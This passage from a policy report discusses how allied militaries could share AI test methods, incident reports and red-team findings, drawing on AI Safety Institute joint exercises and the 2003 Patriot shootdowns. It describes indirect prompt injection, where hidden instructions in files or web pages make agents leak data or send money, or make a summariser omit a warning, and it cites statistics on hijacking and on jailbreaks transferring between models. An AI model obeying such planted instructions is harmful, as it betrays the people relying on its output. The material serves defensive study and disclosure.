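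An AI model also graded every response. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared its grades with the human ones. The two sets of grades differed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Most often, the AI grader had accepted a response because it opened with a warning, even though harmful advice followed. The human judges found an average of 85.1% of one tested model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The paper names both models without linking either to its score.

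Some prompts tested different things in different countries because the laws differed. The Canadian team pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt about copying the poem no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law there. Allies bound by different treaties would have a similar problem. If a planning assistant proposes laying landmines, one army may have to fail the answer while another may accept it.

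In the same exercise, Britain ran hacking tests on Mistral Large, using Cybench, a public set of tasks, and an internal French test set. Japan and Korea provided translations into their own languages. The French set alone produced 130,000 samples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), agreeing on the prompting method beforehand saved the institutes time they would have spent reconciling their logs.

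Having one institute run all the tests is cheaper than having three run the same test, and it keeps the settings consistent, but it makes that institute's errors hard to detect. If Singapore had been the only tester in the first exercise, the Network would probably have published the score of 89.9%. In the second exercise, Australia and Japan each repeated the tests in one language as a check.

Using a single tester also suits military systems because the owner has to give only one ally access. The other allies can judge the outputs if the owner agrees to release them.

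### Agents that fail for the wrong reasons

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, all the Network's members except the United States. But the hacking tests used the American institute's published code for running Cybench.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending messages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send out private data or money. A third group of tasks was ambiguous, or risky in a way the user might not notice, such as sending a document to one of several people with the same name.

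One agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. In the earlier chatbot tests, the rate reached about 99% for some combinations, but the models and tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. Automated graders also did worse with agents. One grader disagreed with human judges on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%.

A good safety score could mean only that an agent was incompetent. On harmless requests, including those with hidden malicious instructions, both agents scored as safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that the agents were worse at carrying out any instruction in Farsi, including malicious ones, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Allies should therefore record whether a system refused a harmful task or tried and failed, because a system that failed for lack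 of skill could succeed after its next update.

For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a fixed limit on the amount of text and a common setting for randomness. Each institute then changed some of these settings while holding the others constant.

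The choice of test affected the results most. In one set of baseline runs, the stronger model succeeded in about 68% of Intercode attempts but only 11% of Cybench attempts. Doubling the text limit barely helped, and going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty. These findings may not hold for stronger models, but they suggest that allies can save much computing time by trying the settings on a few tasks first.

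Many failures had little to do with the models' abilities. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One prompt gave the name of the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", and that error caused four failures in ten attempts. In another task, an agent could not download a file because the test computer failed to find the website, and both models failed all ten attempts. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so tests moved onto them could have many more failures of this kind.

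The joint report contains a mistake of its own. Its detailed analysis shows that more randomness hurt the model it calls E and hardly affected model F, but its list of key findings and the summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reverse these results. An ally that received only the summary would adjust the wrong system. Before allies release a short version of a report, someone who did not write the short version should check it against the full report.

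### What the institutes exchanged

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | What they exchanged | What each did at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Code, output logs, transcripts, scores | Its own test runs and most choices of prompt |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with checks by Australia and Japan; UK for hacking | Translated prompts, responses, grading guides, human judgements, a French test set | Judging in its own languages |
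| July 2025 | Singapore; UK, EU and Australia for hacking | Tasks, simulated tools, records of agents' actions, grading guides, scores | Judging, and extra trials by France and Korea |

The institutes shared much more than allied militaries are known to exchange about AI, and they could do so because most of the material was already public. The French test set is the main exception. The published accounts mention no exchange of unreleased models or of results from tests the institutes run for their own governments.

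The Network also completed all three exercises quickly, in about nine months, less than half the time NATO needed for its 5G standard. It appears not to have published a fourth exercise, and its members have since concentrated on written guidance.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published a list of points its members agree on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, describe each test separately, state their uncertainty, check for faults (for example, by reading transcripts), and consider different languages and cultures. They should also make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Allied militaries could adopt all of these practices without revealing anything.

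The Network also wants evaluators to report enough about their methods and choices for others to replicate the results. This is harder for military allies because, for a weapon, those details would include the configuration, which may be classified.

The members did not settle what evaluators should share and what they should withhold, although they thought the question less pressing for harmless capabilities. Canada's institute has since proposed sharing by default, with some exceptions. The members also could not agree on how flexible a report template should be, or on how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. Whole-system testing matters a great deal to armed forces, which field models inside drones, radars and command posts.

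The first detailed guidance followed in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES, separates how a model produces its outputs from how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always use the same scoring if they want to compare results, but they may vary the prompts and settings if they want to find the best each model can do. Under this rule, Denmark and Norway must count boats and false alarms in the same way, but each may set its own alarm threshold if they want to know how well each detector can perform.

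The guidance also tells evaluators not to adjust a system on the same items they use for its final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping a few items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final test. This works well with thousands of written questions, but splitting a small number of field trials makes the final score much less precise. If the fictional army used 75 of its 100 smoke trials to tune the software and scored it on the other 25, a success rate near 61% would have a 95% interval about 36 points wide, compared with 19 points for all 100. With so few trials, the army should probably tune the software on simulated smoke and keep every real trial for the score.

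Two allies that report testing the same model may have tested different systems, because hosting companies can run a model with different settings or in a compressed form. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record the provider, the model and test code versions, and all relevant settings, and to keep full logs. It also advises them to compare early results with published scores and investigate any large difference, which might mean they are running a degraded copy.

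The document does not cover red-teaming, tests of how much a system helps its human users, or how to interpret results. It refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents, which the Network plans to address next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). After 20 months, the Network had agreed on guidance for the kind of test that is easiest to share.

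### Testing for national security

Some institutes also do sensitive work for their own governments. In November 2024 the American institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce to test advanced models for dangers to national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), the National Security Agency and ten Energy Department laboratories among the taskforce's first members. The taskforce's remit includes conventional military capabilities as well as cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological risks. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

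CAISI gets many of the models for this work from their developers. When it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so evaluators can see what the models can do. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, but the announcement does not include the number of tests conducted there or their results.

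In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Less is public about similar work in Britain. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with the British institute, which would let both governments test the same company's models. There is no public sign that the two governments pool the results.

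These programmes test what a commercial model could do in the wrong hands, not whether a weapon works. But CAISI belongs to the Network and chairs a taskforce that includes the Pentagon's AI office. It could share with the taskforce a method that ten governments have tried, such as the rules for scoring and keeping logs, without passing any classified results back to the Network.

### Rehearsing on an unclassified stand-in

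Allies could copy the Network's approach by practising on a system that has no secrets. Suppose Denmark, Norway and the fictional army each have a classified vehicle recogniser that they will not show the others. They could instead test an openly available detector on 1,000 photographs of lorries and tractors. Each test centre would write down what it will count as a success, run the test on its own machines and send the others its score.

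Suppose the scores are 92%, 91% and 84%. All three centres used the same photographs, so differences in the sample cannot explain the gap. The first and third centres must have got different results on at least 80 photographs. The centres examine these together and find that the third centre's software shrinks each picture before the detector receives it. They correct the fault and repeat the test.

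The centres could not have done this with the classified systems. In the first Network exercise, the institutes needed one another's code, logs and transcripts to explain a gap of a few points. In a classified test, those records would show an ally how the system fails. With a stand-in, the centres can find the faults in their methods first, then test their own systems at home and release only the bands or warnings they have agreed on. If their scores for the stand-in remain two points apart after every correction, they also know that a two-point difference between the classified systems may mean little.

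A stand-in can also show how well each centre tests. One centre could secretly alter the detector so that it misses vehicles with open doors, and see whether the other two notice. If one does not, its allies have reason to be cautious when it reports finding no faults in other systems. Each centre should also run the stand-in on its classified network. If the detector scores 92% outside that network and 80% on it with the same photographs, the fault is in the network or in how the centre set up the test there, and would probably distort the real system's results too.

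The rehearsal becomes less useful as the secrets become more important. Testing a recogniser on photographs of tractors reveals little about how well it would work with smoke, camouflage or a jammed radio link. The allies could make the stand-in more realistic, but, like a detailed test plan, it would begin to reveal what they are worried about. This conflict is worse when testing agents. Seah and colleagues found that crude simulated tools caused errors and sometimes led agents to treat a task as an exercise, so they recommend realistic ones. But a realistic copy of a command system may itself need to be classified.

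The institutes also had little to lose from a bad result. Singapore could publish its faulty score beside the corrected one because the model was not Singapore's and no sailor or soldier depended on it. A defence ministry that finds a similar error in a test of its own drone may already have reported the first figure to parliament and paid a supplier based on it. A rehearsal can show that allies know how to find such errors, but it gives little evidence about whether they would admit to one in their own systems.

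## Reporting incidents and near misses to allies

Since at least the 1980s, NATO members have had flight safety agreements that cover what they tell one another about hazards and who investigates when an accident involves more than one country. These agreements are the closest working model for reporting AI failures. They also cover missiles and uncrewed aircraft, so they presumably apply to some systems that already use AI. No public agreement of this kind appears to exist for military AI in general.

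### Two agreements on flight safety

STANAG 3101 covers routine exchange. According to NATO's *Exchange of Flight Safety Information* (2016), its purpose is to set procedures for sharing safety information on aircraft types, uncrewed aircraft, missiles and national flight-safety contacts. For example, if Norwegian safety staff found a faulty valve in a helicopter that Denmark also flies, they would know whom to call in Copenhagen. The agreement has grown since NATO's *Exchange of Accident/Incident Information Concerning Aircraft and Missiles* (1993), and the latest listed edition dates from 14 September 2021.

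STANAG 3531 covers accidents that involve the equipment, facilities or people of two or more countries. The 1991 edition, NATO's *Safety Investigation and Reporting of Accidents/Incidents Involving Military Aircraft and/or Missiles*, already had this scope, and later editions added uncrewed aircraft. The latest listed edition dates from 31 May 2021. The current texts of both agreements are restricted, so outsiders must rely on older summaries and accounts by people who use the agreements.

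*Safety Investigations with Foreign Partners*, a paper by Naval Safety Command, which investigates US Navy accidents, explains that STANAG 3531 gives each country involved the right to an independent investigation if it asks for one. Annex 13 of the international civil aviation convention does not explicitly give this right. The STANAG also provides for a committee of senior safety officials from each country, who settle disagreements but do not sit on the investigation board.

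In practice, the right depends on the host country. When an American MV-22B aircraft crashed in Norway in March 2022, the Norwegian investigators treated the STANAG as optional. They initially kept the American board away from the crash site and the flight recorder, and accidentally recorded over some of the crew's camera footage. After another MV-22B crashed in Australia in August 2023, a local coroner took control of the site under Australian law, unaware of an act on visiting forces that limited her role. The federal government had to step in, and the matter took several days to resolve. Nepal, which is not in NATO, chose to follow the STANAG after a 2015 helicopter crash, and that investigation ran smoothly. Naval Safety Command advises commanders to agree, before an exercise starts, on how they would investigate an accident.

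AI would make a dispute over access worse. Investigators can examine wreckage once they are allowed to reach it, but they can learn little from a damaged drone about why its software chose a target if another country holds the model and the logs. Partners who want separate investigations of AI incidents need to agree in advance that each may copy the relevant logs, or at least run its own tests on the model under the owner's supervision.

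### Why safety privilege limits sharing

Safety privilege reserves evidence from a safety investigation for preventing future accidents. A pilot who admits to misreading a display may save another pilot's life, but has good reason to keep quiet if the admission could end their career. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), as amended in 2019, allows safety investigators to promise witnesses confidentiality after an aviation or friendly-fire accident. Officials may not use privileged evidence to discipline anyone or decide who pays for the damage. A separate legal investigation, with different staff, gathers evidence for those purposes.

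Besides witness statements, the privilege covers the investigators' findings, analysis of the causes and recommendations, which an ally would most like to read. An American military department may share the investigators' work only with a foreign military safety agency that protects it adequately and agrees to send similar information back. The two sides must also operate similar aircraft or systems and have an international agreement. If the recipient fails to protect the material, the United States suspends sharing until the recipient fixes the problem. Confidential statements and anything that could identify the witness may not be shared.

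The Department of Defense prefers to share totals or sanitised reports where possible, although even these require an agreement. To sanitise a report, a safety centre removes names, the date, the place, the equipment's identification number and any other detail that would identify the accident. It cannot do this for a widely publicised accident, so allies may find it hardest to get the analysis of the best-known cases.

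American investigators cannot promise witnesses confidentiality if any country on a combined board would not give the American part of the report similar protection. Adding a country with weak protection could therefore make the evidence worse for everyone. Even American aircraft mechanics have to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they can see the full causes of accidents, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps*.

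Privilege would cover an AI incident report's explanation of what went wrong, and classification would often cover the facts behind it, such as the model version and sensor settings. An agreement should deal with both restrictions, because allies could not check the explanation or interpret the logs if they received only one of them. It should also let the supplier's engineers speak in confidence, because the person who knows that someone skipped a test may work for the supplier rather than the army.

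### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects on radar and labels them as aircraft or as various kinds of missile. In 2003 it assigned these labels using criteria that engineers had programmed in advance, not machine learning. Its crews still had to decide whether to trust a label on a screen, as the users of many AI systems do.

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes several failures that combined to cause this:

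- The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted identification signal, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the crew.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.
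- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air.
- The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and disabled it. UPI (2003) cites a report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery, closer to the fighting, then made it too. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre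 ordered the launch.

Those three sites shared too much equipment and training to count as independent sources of evidence. The same would be true of three allies' drones if they all ran the same AI model.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If a system recognised all nine missiles but also mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. An error rate of 0.01% in a test report would sound reassuring despite those false alarms, so an incident report needs to include how much friendly air traffic there was.

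### What the inquiries published

British and American investigators examined the Tornado's loss in parallel and shared evidence, including witness statements from both countries. The British board said it could not have built such an accurate picture without the US Army's help. The case is a good precedent for separate national investigations, but the two governments gave the public rather different accounts.

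In May 2004, US Central Command announced that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" after the Tornado's transponder failed, and that there was no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British summary, published the same month, listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or how its crew used it. An ally that read only the American announcement would have checked its aircraft's transponders and might have left its Patriot batteries unchanged.

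Central Command's summary on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to appear and did not explain why the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. The Defense Science Board published a few pages of conclusions in January 2005 and classified its full report. The allies may have received more in private, and they needed it because four other coalition countries had 22 Patriot fire units in the war.

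### What an earlier report could have changed

Exercises had revealed the danger long before 2003. UPI reported that in a 1988 American exercise, Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly aircraft half the time when jamming blocked identification signals and radio, and 6% of the time when the signals worked. A 1993 test again produced unacceptable levels of simulated friendly fire. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

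If Britain had received a blunt account of these results before the war, it could have checked every aircraft's transponder in the air and planned routes around the batteries. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended the in-air checks, but only after the accident. A check after take-off might have revealed the Tornado's fault, and its crew could then have followed the procedures for flying without a working transponder. The account would also have given the other countries with Patriots a reason to narrow their missile criteria to the threat from Iraq.

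A delay might also have helped. UPI describes a simulation from the mid-1990s in which crews who waited 60 seconds before firing reduced friendly fire by 86% without letting more hostile aircraft through. The British board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed. However, the simulation concerned aircraft, and the crew believed a missile was about to hit them. If they had been right, they might not have survived a minute's wait.

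It is less clear that another report would have saved White. Everyone knew about the Tornado within days, and a British commander assured his crews that the Americans had changed their rules and there was no danger of it happening again. White had written home that he was worried about Patriots. He needed a fix that worked, but neither he nor the British commander could test one. An incident report should therefore describe what has been fixed and the evidence that the fix works.

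The problem continued after the 2003 version of Patriot. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and nearly hit another, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts.

Machine learning would make such cases harder to investigate. The British board could examine Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad. A neural network has no written criteria to examine, so investigators may have to run the model many times on altered versions of the same radar track to find the cause of the error.

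### When an AI report is due

What allies report would depend on how they define an AI incident. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, define it as harm that can be directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include events that could have caused harm but did not. For military use, it is better to keep incidents and near misses separate, because they need different deadlines, and to ask only whether the AI contributed. The Tornado's loss had eight contributory factors, so lawyers could argue for years about whether it was directly linked to Patriot's software.

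The US Department of Defense classes an event as a "mishap", its term for an accident, if it causes unintended death, injury, illness or damage. This definition works for a helicopter crash but could exclude some AI errors. If an AI system labels a farmer's lorry as a missile launcher and a crew destroys it, the event might not count as a mishap, because the crew intended to destroy the lorry. The test for AI should be whether the system's output was wrong.

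A national safety centre could require a report in four situations:

1. An AI system's output, action or failure to act contributed to death, injury or serious damage.
2. Someone stopped an action that the system had started or recommended and that would have caused such harm.
3. A crew took the system out of use because it behaved in a way they could not explain.
4. Anyone suspected that an enemy had interfered with the system, even if nobody could prove it.

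The second trigger needs a limit, or the centre will receive more reports than it can handle. The Danish boat detector in the earlier example raised 630 false alarms in one test, and a sailor would have needed only a glance through binoculars to dismiss most of them. A false alarm should count as a near miss only when someone had begun to act on it, for instance by aiming a weapon or changing a ship's course. Faults that testers find before a system enters service need a different channel, because nobody has yet been in danger.

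The unit using the system should report to its own safety centre, which then informs the allies that operate the same system. The supplier should have to provide logs but not decide who hears about the failure, since it may hope to sell those allies the next version. If the incident harmed another country's people, both countries should file a report, because they may disagree about what happened.

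### A first notice within hours

American rules require notice of friendly fire within 48 hours, but the notice goes to an American military office, not to allies. A 48-hour deadline might have been too slow even in 2003, when the F-16 incident followed the Tornado's loss within about two days. Allies should receive a first notice within six hours of an incident and 24 hours of a near miss, with a fuller account after 30 days. Safety centres should adjust these proposed figures after a few exercises.

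The first notice has to be short. The list used by DSA, Britain's defence safety authority, starts with the place, the time, any known casualties and a contact. The American friendly-fire notice is also supposed to cover causal factors, which few people will know after two days. A wrong early guess can mislead an ally, so the sender should be free to write "unknown".

One example is the near miss from the first section, in which air-defence software labels a friendly drone as hostile and an officer cancels the launch. The details below are invented.

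| Field | First notice | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Code for the version in use; software updated nine days ago | Alarm threshold, sensors, data links and what the update changed |
| Conditions | Night, with many friendly drones nearby | Weather, jamming, numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft |
| System output | Labelled a friendly drone as hostile | Confidence score, sensor data and how the label changed over time |
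| Operator action | Officer cancelled the launch | Time available, what the screen showed and why the officer doubted it |
| Harm | None; two sailors were near the drone's path | What would probably have happened without the officer |
| Cause | Unknown; enemy interference not ruled out | Contributing factors, with the investigators' confidence in each |
| Fix | Confirm hostile drones by a second sensor before firing | Permanent fix and the results of a retest |

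An ally can act on the first notice without knowing the cause. It can look up the version code to see whether its ships run the same software, and tell their officers to check a second sensor. The fuller account helps engineers and trainers. Its most useful part may be the entry on the officer's doubts, because other crews could learn to notice the same clue.

The sender should suggest the mildest precaution that will keep people safe. If every notice led all allies to switch off their air defences, an enemy could disarm the whole alliance by provoking one unusual malfunction.

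Crews also need to save the evidence before they restart anything. An AI system can clear its logs when it reboots, and an agent can change its stored memory in the next session, so evidence can be lost just as the camera footage in Norway was overwritten. The first person on the scene should copy the model, settings, memory and recent inputs before starting the paperwork.

Even a short notice can leak capabilities. A reader of the example learns that the software struggles with crowds of friendly drones. Sanitising would remove the date and place because they could reveal where the ship was, but allies need both to spot a pattern of attacks. ICAO's *Global Safety Information Management Exchange* (2024), an American and Australian guide for civil aviation regulators, describes removing identifying details in stages, because data that still includes them is the most useful for analysis. Allies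 could adapt this by letting a few named officials in each country see the exact time and place, while crews receive only the version code and the precaution.

### Mandatory, voluntary or mixed

Dixon and Frase compare three ways of collecting reports. In a mandatory scheme, organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. In a voluntary one, individuals and groups can choose whether to report. In citizen reporting, the public, journalists and watchdogs provide the information. After studying healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, Dixon and Frase conclude that none of the three methods is adequate alone. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare, for example, missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They recommend combining the methods, with common data standards and an independent body to investigate serious cases.

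Wei and Heim examine incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They find that few schemes serve both learning and accountability, because each goal calls for a different design. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest separate schemes for the two goals, and point out that America's civil aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

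Evidence from aviation supports collecting reports from several kinds of people. One study estimated that airlines and others reported 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the collision database and added details to another 7%. After a military AI failure, the operator, the maintainer, the supplier and a neighbouring ally's radar crew may each know something the others do not.

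| Scheme | What allies would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Reports of most deaths and serious damage, in a common format | Units may define a near miss narrowly to avoid filing |
| Voluntary | Near misses and doubts that only the crew knows about | Many gaps, and no reliable failure rates |
| Citizen | Harm that the armed force missed or denied | Little technical detail, and hard to check |
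| Mixed | Serious incidents by rule, near misses in confidence | More channels to run, with duplicate reports |

Allies would do best to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Reporting should be mandatory for harm and for near misses in which someone had already aimed a weapon. Crews should be able to report lesser events in confidence. No ally can fine another for staying silent, so each government would have to order its own forces to report and promise its allies that it will pass the reports on. Civilians and aid groups also need a way to report incidents, because an armed force may not know that its software picked out the wrong lorry.

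Voluntary reports can be useful even if most crews never file one. Suppose a fault causes four near misses a year in each of five allied forces, and crews report one in ten, each deciding independently. A single force has about a 34% chance of receiving at least one report in a year. If the five share their reports, the chance rises to about 88%. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often the fault occurs. A country whose crews are honest about near misses will file more reports and appear to have the worst software, so allies should never rank one another by how many reports they file.

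A confidential scheme could protect officials as well as pilots. An army could label an embarrassing inquiry as privileged and tell the victims' families nothing. The British Tornado summary is a good model for avoiding this, because it explained the causes in some detail without naming the Patriot crew. Allies could make a similar public summary a condition of the privilege whenever someone has died, and leave out details that would help an attacker.

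### What civilian schemes miss

Civilian law does little to fill the gap. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws. California's, which is in force, sets a deadline of 15 days, and New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets one of 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Both laws place the duty to report on the companies that develop the largest models, but a company may never learn that its model failed on a classified network.

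Public trackers are also a poor substitute, since they depend on news reports. The AI Incident Database's entry on White's death, *Incident 445*, attributes the Patriot to the US Navy, although the Army fired it. The entry also treats the system as AI, so a count of military AI incidents based on the database would include a case of conventional automation. Early news reports conflicted over whether Iraqi or friendly fire had brought the aircraft down, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*.

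A tracker can also include events in which nothing went wrong. An OECD monitor uses AI to classify news stories, and its entry *US Army Tests AI Systems to Manage Battlefield Data Overload in Europe* labels an ordinary army test a "hazard" because the system might cause harm in a future war. By that standard, nearly every military AI project is a hazard, so the label doesn't help an ally identify which ones have failed.

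Enemy interference is harder to handle, because safety rules depend on investigators being able to tell an accident from an attack. The Department of Defense's accident rules exclude sabotage and damage caused directly by an enemy, but they cover suspected friendly fire. If an enemy's false signals lead a drone's software to attack a friendly vehicle, the event is both an attack and a software failure. Safety staff may leave it to intelligence officers, who look for the culprit and may never tell other users that the software is easy to fool.

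Allies should therefore send the first notice to both safety and intelligence staff before anyone has established the cause. Safety investigators can examine why the software accepted the false signals while intelligence staff find out who sent them. Even if the sender's identity is too secret to share, allies still need to know why the software accepted the signals.

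## Passing on red-team findings and unfixed weaknesses

Unlike an incident report, a red-team finding describes harm that an enemy could still cause, and anyone who reads it can exploit the weakness until someone fixes it. This makes details of an unfixed weakness the most dangerous information an ally can share. They may also be the most urgent to share, because other allies may rely on the same model and can't guard against a weakness they don't know about.

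Suppose Norway's red team tests an AI assistant that summarises intelligence reports, and finds that a planted document can make the assistant leave a warning out of its summary. Denmark and the Netherlands use the same assistant, while Canada uses one built on another company's model. Norway has to decide whom to tell, how much and when. The software industry has a settled procedure for this, called coordinated disclosure, but military AI appears to have no public equivalent.

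### How often an attack works on other models

Canada needs to know whether the attack would also work on its own model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best public evidence, from a competition in which 464 participants tried to hijack 13 leading models by hiding instructions in material the models had to read, such as emails, files and web pages. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

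The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten the most robust model worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten other models rarely worked on the most robust one, and those from one of the more vulnerable models never did. One group of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 test scenarios.

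If Norway's assistant runs on a robust model, Canada should assume that its own assistant may be exposed too. A finding from a weak Norwegian model is much weaker evidence that a stronger Canadian model is exposed.

These rates may be higher than real attackers would achieve. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, and they saw more of each model's task than an enemy normally would. The models also date from 2025. The organisers have kept repeating the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

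Jailbreaks also carry over between models. In *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks, the most transferable method succeeded against other models about 43% of the time on average. If four allies each used a different model, and each model had an independent 43% chance of sharing a weakness found in a fifth ally's model, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 89%. Real models are not independent, since their makers use similar data and methods. Both studies tested language models, so their figures may not apply to image recognisers or the striped sheet.

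### From finding to publication

Coordinated disclosure gives the people who can fix a weakness time to do so before the details spread. Norway could follow the same order:

1. Confirm the weakness. The red team repeats the attack, because a model may not respond the same way twice, and records the configuration. It also tries the attack on any other models it can reach.
2. Tell the owner or supplier. The supplier receives everything it needs to reproduce the failure, through a channel that protects the details.
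3. Warn exposed allies. Denmark and the Netherlands receive protective advice, such as having a person read the original reports before acting on a summary. Canada receives the same advice if the attack works on its model, or if nobody has been able to check.
4. Share the technical detail after the fix. The other users need examples of the attack to check that the fix works with their own settings.
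5. Publish a general lesson. Norway might advise anyone who uses AI summaries to check for omissions, without naming the assistant.

Norway can't count on the supplier to do the third step. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. The person who finds a flaw usually has to tell each company separately, on forms that range from 7 fields to 53. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, the version and how the user reached it, but of these details, most forms collect only the model's name. Only two forms have a field for whether the finder has already made the flaw public, which recipients consider critical for deciding what to fix first.

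Longpre and colleagues built a system that can send one report to several companies and coordinating bodies. They acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so their system does not keep the reports. An alliance could likewise send each finding directly to the countries that need it and keep only a record of who received it.

The sender still has to know which allies a flaw affects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations subscribe to tags, so a company hears about every flaw in its own model. For armed forces, a list of subscribers would reveal which country uses which model. One trusted office could hold the list, match it to the configuration codes in test reports, and pass on warnings without showing any ally the others' subscriptions.

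Fixes for AI weaknesses are also harder to verify than fixes for ordinary software flaws. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky et al., 2026) identifies 31 classes of weakness in generative AI, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, but retraining a model may stop the attacks the supplier knows about and leave close variants working. Norway should therefore try new versions of the attack before it declares the problem solved.

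Some weaknesses may have no fix for years. In ordinary software, the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles flaw reports, normally publishes a flaw after 45 days even if the supplier has not fixed it. Allies would hardly want to publish weaknesses in their own defences, but they could agree that after 45 days the finder may give the technical detail to exposed allies, who could then build their own protection or stop using the system.

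### Before or after the fix

The main reason to wait for a fix before warning allies is that any recipient might leak the finding while the weakness can still be exploited. A warning is also of little use to an ally that can't act on it, and crews may lose trust in a system that the supplier will repair within days. But an enemy may already know about the weakness, and an ally that receives no warning will keep relying on the system in the meantime.

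The invented figures below show what the choice depends on. Five allies use a model, one of them finds a weakness, and the fix takes six weeks. As before, each country that is told about the finding has a 1% yearly chance of leaking it. An enemy that learns of the weakness uses it at once, and a warning to the other four users halves the chance that the attack does harm. The table gives the chance of a harmful attack before the fix.

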